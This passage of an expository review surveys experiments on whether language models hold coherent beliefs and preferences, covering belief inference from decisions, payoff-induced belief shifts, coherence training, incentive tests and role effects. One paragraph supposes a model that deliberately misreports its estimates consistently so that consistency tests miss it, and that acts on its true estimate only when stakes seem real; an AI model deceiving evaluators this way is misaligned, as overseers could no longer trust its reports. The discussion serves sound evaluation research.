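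The stated probability alone did nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90 per cent of the full method's improvement over guessing. (If guessing scored 0.50, the full method 0.90 and the stated probability alone 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 per cent.) It did considerably worse for weak models. An experimenter studying a strong model can therefore often ask one question instead of 16, at least in domains like these.

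Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with the inferred belief in place of the stated probability. They measured how strongly the decision and the true outcome still vary together at a given belief, as a share of how common the outcome is. The earlier example, with illness in 30 per cent of tested patients and 10 per cent of untested ones, would score 25 per cent. Highly capable models averaged below 5 per cent. The inferred belief had a slight advantage because it drew on all 16 answers, including the decision under test. Yamin and colleagues also used different models and cases, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the low scores are consistent with the idea that much of the earlier failure came from noise in single answers.

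### New framings and new domains

So far, the method had seen earlier examples of every question it had to predict. A harder test is to predict kinds of question it had never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder gave all the decisions with stated terms a common formula:

log-odds of yes = α + β × [log-odds of *z* − log-odds of τⱼ],

where τⱼ is the threshold that the instruction implies. They fitted α and β to two of the three framings, such as thresholds and cost ratios, and predicted the answers to the third, such as bets. They also fitted the formula to two domains and predicted the third, and then combined both tests, so that the framing and the domain were new.

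When the belief was inferred from other decisions, concordance stayed close to 1 for the most capable models and R² was roughly 60 to 80 per cent, even in the combined test. Inferring the belief from the assessments gave similar results, except that R² was lower when Werewolf was the new domain. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is the most impressive result in the paper. A flexible enough statistical method could fit arbitrary habits to each of the 16 questions, but here it had no data from the new questions to fit. It could succeed on them only if the models combined roughly the same estimate of each case with whatever terms the prompt stated.

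### One belief on several scales

Weaker models did worse on new framings partly because they did not apply the stated terms consistently. Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds of three models with the instructed ones. The thresholds of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, were closest to the instructed ones, and those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further away. Weaker models also had different thresholds for framings that should be equivalent, often needing a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the same action in another framing.

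Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may have one degree of belief about a case but not hold it as a probability. The model would then express the same confidence on a different scale for each type of question. An experimenter could still use the answers to rank patients by risk, but would need a separate conversion for each type of question, similar to Offerman's correction for scoring rules.

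The results can't distinguish this account from one about utility. Suppose a model accepts bets at 4 to 1 only when its belief is above one third, although the break-even point is 20 per cent. It may give losses twice the weight of gains, or it may halve the odds it assigns to winning whenever a question mentions a bet. Both subtract log 2 from the same sum, so they predict the same threshold at each of the four sets of odds. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could explain the betting results. The inconsistent thresholds are therefore only weak evidence about how a weaker model represents its beliefs.

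Inconsistent scales also can't fully explain the weaker models' poor results. Concordance for a single question depends only on the order of the predictions, and shifting the threshold doesn't change that order. Yet weaker models had much lower concordance even when the method fitted each question separately. Their choices rose with the inferred belief, but weakly and with a lot of noise. Smolin and Wilder write more cautiously in their discussion that it may not be productive to view early models as having beliefs. For the weakest models, that seems to fit the evidence better than the suggestion of one belief on several scales.

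### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Each of the 16 prompts told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so it reasoned from scratch each time and might have reached a different view of the same patient. This gives practical importance to Wilder's question of whether a belief is held by the bare model or by the model partway through a conversation.

Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason five times about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability each time. This gave 750 answers per model and domain.

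About half of the variance in the model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning it had written. The rest came from differences between answers that followed the same reasoning. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each source alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. The share alone doesn't show whether beliefs moved a lot, because the total variance could be small.

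In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Assessments and decisions predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, sometimes much better, but they still predicted each other to some extent when they followed different reasoning about the same case. Much of a model's belief about a case seems to stay the same across conversations, with the rest settled as the model reasons. If so, the main experiment underestimates how consistent a model is within a single conversation, because it compares answers from 16 separate conversations.

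A less interesting explanation for part of the effect is that a model that has just written that a patient's risk is fairly low can see that sentence when it answers, and only has to turn the phrase into a number or a decision. Filbry and colleagues' tests within one chat had the same weakness. Either way, an experimenter who measures a belief at the start of a long task should not assume that the model still holds it at the end. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, warn that the beliefs a model shows in its answers and actions may change unnoticed as text builds up in its context.

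### Whether the hidden number is a belief

Wilder says that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The method therefore requires that a higher *z* always make a yes more likely and that *z* be on the same scale as the stated probability. The researchers also tried two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

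If a model's utilities gave more weight to missing the disease in some patients than in others, its decisions would vary in ways its probability reports did not, and a second number could capture this. Adding a second number brought no improvement, which suggests that such differences in utility were small here. But with only about 100 test cases per domain, the experiment could have missed modest ones.

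*z* may instead measure how alarming a case looks. A model that says yes more readily to alarming cases could give well-ordered answers to many of the 16 questions, but it would have more trouble matching the instructed thresholds, which GPT-5.6 Terra nearly matched. All the bets paid out if the event happened, so adding bets that the patient is *healthy* would be a useful check. As *z* rises, a model acting on a belief should accept fewer of these bets, whereas one that merely says yes to alarming cases would accept more. The stated thresholds also ran only from 5 to 33.3 per cent, so those 12 decisions are of little use for testing whether a model distinguishes a belief of 50 per cent from one of 90.

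The prompt set the payoffs in these 12 decisions, so a model can follow the instructions by estimating the risk and comparing it with the stated terms, regardless of what it wants. Because the model's own utilities matter less, the experiment measures beliefs better but shows little about those utilities. Only the plain decision left the model to decide how to weigh the errors. One could calculate a cost ratio from the threshold fitted to that decision, but it would depend on the stated probability in the same way as the ratios that Yamin and colleagues fitted.

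Deliberate misreporting is harder to rule out. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 40 per cent but has some reason to make its estimate appear to be 10. If it often wrote "10 per cent" but decided as though the risk were 40, the inconsistency would show up in its fitted thresholds. But if it used the false figure in every answer, including the bets, Smolin and Wilder's method would recover the false figure. If the model shifted all its estimates in this way without changing their order, it would also pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

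An interpretationist might say that a model believes 10 per cent if it acts on 10 per cent in every situation, but an experiment covers only the situations that the researchers thought to include. The model might use its true estimate once it took the stakes to be real. Evidence from inside the model could help detect this. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* reports that altering internal representations of truth reliably changes behaviour, which is evidence about causes that prediction from answers alone can't provide. If such a representation encoded a risk of 40 per cent while all 16 answers implied 10, researchers would have a reason to doubt the answers.

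## Whether beliefs stay fixed when payoffs and wording change

Smolin and Wilder varied the stated costs to find where a model's answer switched. Any method that varies payoffs works only if the model's belief stays the same throughout. Savage's theory assumes this, because it gives each state one probability whatever prizes the agent could win in it. A real agent's beliefs may change with the payoffs. For example, a doctor who has just heard that a missed diagnosis would be disastrous may start to think the disease is more likely.

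Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, when it has read only the patient's record, but multiplies those odds by √*r* when the prompt adds that a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. It then orders the test when *r* × √*r* is greater than 9, which happens once *r* passes about 4.3. An experimenter who assumed a fixed belief would infer from this threshold that the model put the risk at 19 per cent. Another model would make the same choices if it kept its belief at 10 per cent but exaggerated how bad a miss is, treating a stated ratio of *r* as *r* × √*r*.

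To tell them apart, the experimenter can keep the evidence the same, ask the model for the probability with and without the payoffs, and compare the answers. Payoffs can themselves be evidence, so a difference is not always a mistake. For example, a bookmaker who offers odds of 10 to 1 against an event probably thinks it unlikely.

### The same evidence with different stakes

Yamin and Wilder, with three researchers at Microsoft, ran this test in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and phishing websites, and turned ten records from each into prose. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model first gave the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out, without seeing any actions or payoffs. The average of five answers was its *reference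 belief*.

In a new conversation, the model saw the same evidence along with a decision, and reported both a probability and an action. The cost of a false alarm relative to a miss was 10 to 1, 10 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 10 or 1 to 10, so the thresholds for acting were 90.9, 83.3, 50, 16.7 and 9.1 per cent. The prompts never stated the threshold. They presented each pair of costs in eight ways, which fall into four groups:

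| Group | Versions | What the model compares |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | A certain cost and a possible loss |
| Staking money | Bet, trading contract | A stake that pays off if the event happens, and doing nothing |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Lawyer-style contingency fee, holding out for a better price | A certain payment and a larger one that depends on the event |
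| Ratios only | Costs of mistakes, rewards for correct decisions | Two actions, with no amounts given |

The researchers measured two errors. The first is the average gap between the reference belief and the probability reported with the decision. Random variation produces some gap even if the payoffs have no effect. If both kinds of answer had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, the average gap would be √(2/π) × √(10² + 10²/5), or about 8.7 points. The researchers estimated this noise for each model and removed it, so in this example a raw gap of 20 points would shrink to √(20² − 8.7²), or about 18 points.

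The second error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same answer. Suppose the model should act when the probability is above 9.1 per cent, and its reference belief is 30 per cent. If it reports 5 per cent and declines to act, its belief has shifted but its decision follows from the new belief. If it reports 30 per cent and declines, its belief has held steady but it has misapplied the payoffs. The model makes the same choice in both cases, so the choice alone would not distinguish these failures.

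The six models were open ones from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just written, whereas deciding by coin toss would contradict it half the time. Their beliefs also shifted by 16 to 24 points more than noise would explain.

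Written reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8 per cent of decisions in Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, while the smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15–50 per cent. Across the six models, however, beliefs shifted by 10 to 27 points even when the models reasoned or saw a worked example. A model's choices can therefore closely follow a belief it would not have held without the payoffs.

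Some of the shift may have been reasonable. In the insurance version with the lowest threshold, a premium of 100 buys cover of 1,100. Insurers don't usually sell cover at a loss, so a model might infer that the risk is no more than about 9 per cent. The researchers counted any such inference as distortion. The versions that give only ratios contain no prices, so comparing them with the insurance and betting versions would show how much of the shift came from treating prices as evidence.

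### Training models to keep belief and payoff apart

The researchers then trained the models on examples of the desired procedure. In each example, the correct probability was the model's own reference belief, and the correct action was the best one given that belief and the stated costs. They never trained on what actually happened to the student or the loan, so the training rewarded consistency rather than accuracy. They kept five subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, out of all training. They also repeated the training eight times, leaving out a different pair of versions each time. In four of these runs, the pair made up a whole group in the table.

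Training on short answers reduced contradictory decisions in every model and every test. The improvement carried over to new subjects, where error rates were within three percentage points of those on familiar subjects for five models and lower for the sixth. It carried over less well to new ways of presenting the payoffs. When training left out a whole group of presentations, 16 to 43 per cent of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. Training on written reasoning usually gave better decisions, with errors below 2 per cent on familiar presentations for the three best models. But on groups left out of training, three of the six models did worse than they had with written reasoning before they were trained.

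The shift in belief followed the opposite pattern. Short-answer training reduced it to between 2 and 12 points. Unfamiliar versions added at most 2 points, but unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled it.

It is unclear whether the models could already keep belief separate from utility or learned to do so in training. The larger models could already combine a probability with stated costs when they reasoned, so training mostly made that ability more reliable. The evidence that they could already keep their beliefs steady is weaker. Beliefs shifted more on new subjects, which suggests that the models partly learned what to write about particular kinds of case. If they had only learned to ignore payoffs when estimating a probability, their beliefs should have been as steady for wildfires as for loans. They did learn something general too, because beliefs on new subjects were still steadier than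 before short-answer training.

Training only a model's probability reports to stay steady when payoffs and wording change could test whether its reports and decisions depend on the same belief. If the decisions changed to match the steadier probabilities, both would seem to depend on the same belief. If they didn't, the training would have changed only what the model wrote. Either result would describe the trained model, not the original.

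### Decisions with a cost missing

In half of another set of problems, the researchers withheld the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to give a probability, list any missing costs, and make a decision only if both costs were given.

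Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 per cent of problems. The paper says they rarely noticed a missing cost. They must also have failed on some problems where nothing was missing, because a model that always answered "enough information" would have scored 50 per cent.

Short-answer training raised the scores to 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the rest. But the models trained on this task still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27 per cent of the complete problems. The researchers did better by combining two trained models, one to spot missing costs and another to decide the complete problems by reasoning. For five of the six models, the combination gave the right answer in 88 to 99 per cent of all problems.

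The researchers treat any action as unjustified when a cost is missing. That is sensible for an assistant applying somebody else's priorities, but an agent with its own utilities could use those instead. Economists would infer a model's utilities from these decisions, such as whether to screen a patient. They would learn nothing about the model's own costs if it were trained to decline such decisions.

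### Payoffs that nobody receives

In all these problems, the stated payoffs are only instructions, so the decisions don't show whether the model cares about winning or losing money. An experimenter could test whether an outcome matters to a model by making that outcome depend on the model's performance.

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tried this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (also described in the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*). They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using the method of *Utility Engineering*. Then they told each model that it was entering a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation programme expected to save 60 giant pandas.

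The models wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. A model did each task twice, once for a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for a promised outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They compared 8,400 pairs, each in both orders.

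If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the judges should have chosen the work done for those outcomes more than half the time. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect differences in quality:

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of wins for the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
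| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than having nothing at stake. A plea for effort did improve the work, so the models were not already doing their best. Letting the models reason made no difference on the essay task, the only one where this was tested. The interval still allows a small effect of three or four points.

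The only partial exception was with political policies. In the pairs with the largest gaps in utility, the work for the preferred policy won more often. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to worse work for disliked policies, similar to the effect of harmful outcomes. The fitted utilities may therefore predict some reluctance, even if they don't predict extra effort.

### Why a promise may fail to motivate

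Even an agent with strong preferences might not respond to these promises. Extra care raises its expected utility by *q* × *d* × *U*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to the sponsor funding the outcome if it wins, *d* is how much it thinks extra care would raise its chance of winning, and *U* is the utility it would gain from the outcome. For the same *d*, an agent that values the outcome at 100 but thinks the sponsor has only a 1 per cent chance of funding it has the same incentive as one that values it at 1 and fully believes the promise. The experiment measures the product, so a null result doesn't show that *U* is small.

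One reader of the post objected that a model could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that describing harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work. This shows that the models took in the text, but not that they believed it, since training to avoid harmful requests could make a model do worse work for a bioweapons sponsor whether or not it thought the sponsor existed. The post's other reply is more convincing. Two language models checked the reasoning of the models that reasoned first, and found that those models treated the competition as real much more often than they expressed suspicion. The value of *d* is still unknown, but giving the model different chances of winning with ordinary and with careful work would help to measure it.

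Another reader asked how people would behave in the same situation. Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison, and they didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost. It would be useful to know whether people write better essays for a cause they prefer when they, like the models, have only an experimenter's word that the cause will benefit.

A third objection cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models tended to choose the tasks they rated as more motivating, and that these ratings correlated strongly with effort and performance. But the ratings compared different tasks, and as the post's reply points out, a model that says it likes a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome, which is a better test of whether the outcome matters.

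*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, and the post makes the stronger claim that they are "likely not" one. The experiment supports the narrower claim that these preferences did not increase effort. A preference can do harm without affecting effort, for example by influencing which charity a model recommends for a donation. Slama and colleagues, whose related work the paper summarises, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Donation advice also has a more credible consequence than an imaginary prize, because a user might act on it.

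An experimenter could make the promise true by funding the winning outcome. That would remove the deception but wouldn't by itself change the model's behaviour, because the model would receive the same text whether or not anybody paid. For its behaviour to change, the model would also need a reason to believe the promise.

### Roles and budgets

Telling a model that it is a "world-class" essayist changed its work more than promising it an outcome it preferred. Roles can also change the choices that economists use to infer utilities. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic assistant. In each role, the model divided a budget of 100 points between two goods in 25 rounds, and Wen repeated this 100 times. On Afriat's index, where 1 means no contradictions among the choices, the basic assistant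 averaged 0.916, the economist 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127.

These figures are hard to trust. Wen counts fewer violations of the revealed-preference axiom for the biotechnology expert (88) than for the basic assistant (99). At most 88 of the expert's 100 runs contained a violation, so at least 12 must have had an index of 1. For the average to be 0.127, the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01, so almost none of their contradictions would disappear until the budgets were cut by 99 per cent. Unreadable answers or a coding mistake could more easily produce such a figure than strange preferences could.

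His figures for the GPT model studied earlier have a similar problem. Three violations in 100 runs can't give an average index of 0.873, since at least 97 runs must score 1. Chen and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, reported higher averages. They also found that the model's scores changed little when they assigned it an age or gender, but depended on how they worded the choices.

Other evidence suggests that assigning models a role has a smaller effect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), telling twelve models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to questions based on prospect theory by about four percentage points.

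Assigning a model a role might also change its beliefs. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) assigns models the role of a household or a chief executive because its authors expect the household to give more weight to personal income and the executive to national output. If a model invests more as the executive than as the household, the reason could be a more optimistic forecast rather than a greater willingness to take risks. An experimenter who compares roles should therefore ask the model for probabilities in each role.

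### Fairness under different descriptions

Cook and colleagues tested how stable a model's estimated preferences are. They used a *dictator game*, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a sum of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a Player A who wants only money should offer nothing.

Two models suggested much lower offers when advising a player than they made when playing. As an adviser to Player A, Mistral Small 3.2 suggested offering about 6 per cent of the money. It offered about 51 per cent when the prompt described the same game and asked it to play as A, and about 29 per cent when the prompt addressed it directly as a participant. Llama 4 Scout suggested about 1 per cent as an adviser and offered around 45 per cent under both player prompts. An adviser may reasonably put a client's income first, so the difference need not mean that the models' own view of fairness changed.

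The models' explanations also give reason to doubt that they all understood the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Acceptance matters in the better-known *ultimatum game*, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game. If Phi 4 confused the two, its generous offer partly reflected a false belief about what a refusal would do, and anyone who assumed it understood the rules would mistake the effect of that belief for a preference for equality.

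Cook and colleagues estimated the strength of that preference with a random utility model. If *x* is the share offered, its value to Player A is

(1 − *x*) − α × max(1 − 2*x*, 0) − β × max(2*x* − 1, 0),

where α is the dislike of keeping more than half and β the dislike of keeping less. The chance of each offer follows the softmax formula with noise *s*. For offers below one half, the probabilities depend only on (2α − 1)/*s*, and for offers above one half only on (1 + 2β)/*s*. Two quantities can't determine three unknowns. For example, α = 1, β = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3 predict exactly the same offers as α = 1.5, β = 1.5 and *s* = 0.6.

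The paper reports values of α between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model it could fit except Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.42 for people. The formula implies that α exceeds 0.5 for any model that favours an equal split. So the data support the conclusion that most models were more inequality-averse than the human average, but not the estimates of how much more.

The researchers then described the game as a currency trade, in which the trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer. A player who wants only money should still offer zero, and most models' offers moved towards zero. Cook and colleagues treat this change in wording as steering the models' preferences. But somebody who shares a windfall equally with a stranger has no reason to give a bank half the value of a currency holding. The two versions involve the same amounts but different outcomes, so a model's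 answers could change even if its preferences stayed fixed.

A *control vector* changes the model's internal activity instead of the description. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it answered new questions. Vectors built from the currency problem also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, moving them towards zero in one direction and towards an equal split in the other. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, moved towards equal splits. This shows that something inside the models affects their offers under both descriptions. But since the vectors came from instructions to be rational or fair, they may work by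 making the model act as if it had been given one.

### Patience in a job search

The second task produced less stable estimates. In it, a worker receives unemployment benefit and one wage offer a day, and must either accept the wage permanently or keep looking. The lowest wage that a model accepts implies a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of money received tomorrow. The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a payment ten days away would be worth about 11 per cent of an immediate one.

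When Cook and colleagues described the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset, the estimated discount factor rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Phi 4. Control vectors changed Phi 4's estimated patience considerably but left Gemma 3's unchanged.

These numbers probably don't measure patience. The model was instructed in the job-search prompt to maximise its lifetime income, which already determines how it should value future wages. A model that accepted a low wage may have underestimated its chance of a better offer or miscalculated the benefit of waiting, and either mistake would look like impatience in the analysis. Asking the model how likely it was to receive a better offer within a week would help to separate these explanations.

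### The model or the character

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that revealed-preference theory assumes a single agent, but results on language models vary with the prompt, the model and its version. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model told to act as an economist answered yes when asked if it was role-playing. Its choices in that role may show how the model predicts an economist would choose.

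Comparing many roles helps to show which results come from the model rather than the role. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional identities, such as a secretary in Dallas, and collected about 25,000 offers from each model. In six of the models, the identity explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in offers. One related model, playing an accountant, offered 45 per cent and justified the offer in accounting terms. The tendency to share fairly evenly therefore seems to come from these models themselves, at least in this game. For Gemma 3, identity explained about two thirds of the variation, so its offers mostly reflect the character it was given.

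The same distinction limits what the other experiments show. Zhou and Ackerman tested utilities that came from each model's own choices, so their null result is about the models themselves, but the improvement from "world-class" is about a role. Wen's low scores, if they are real, describe o1-mini playing a biotechnology expert or an economist. The experiment on 20 datasets assigned the models a job for each decision, such as loan officer or cardiologist, and stated the costs. The shifts in belief are therefore evidence about how the models estimate risks in those jobs, and the decisions show how well they apply the costs they were given rather than what the models themselves value.
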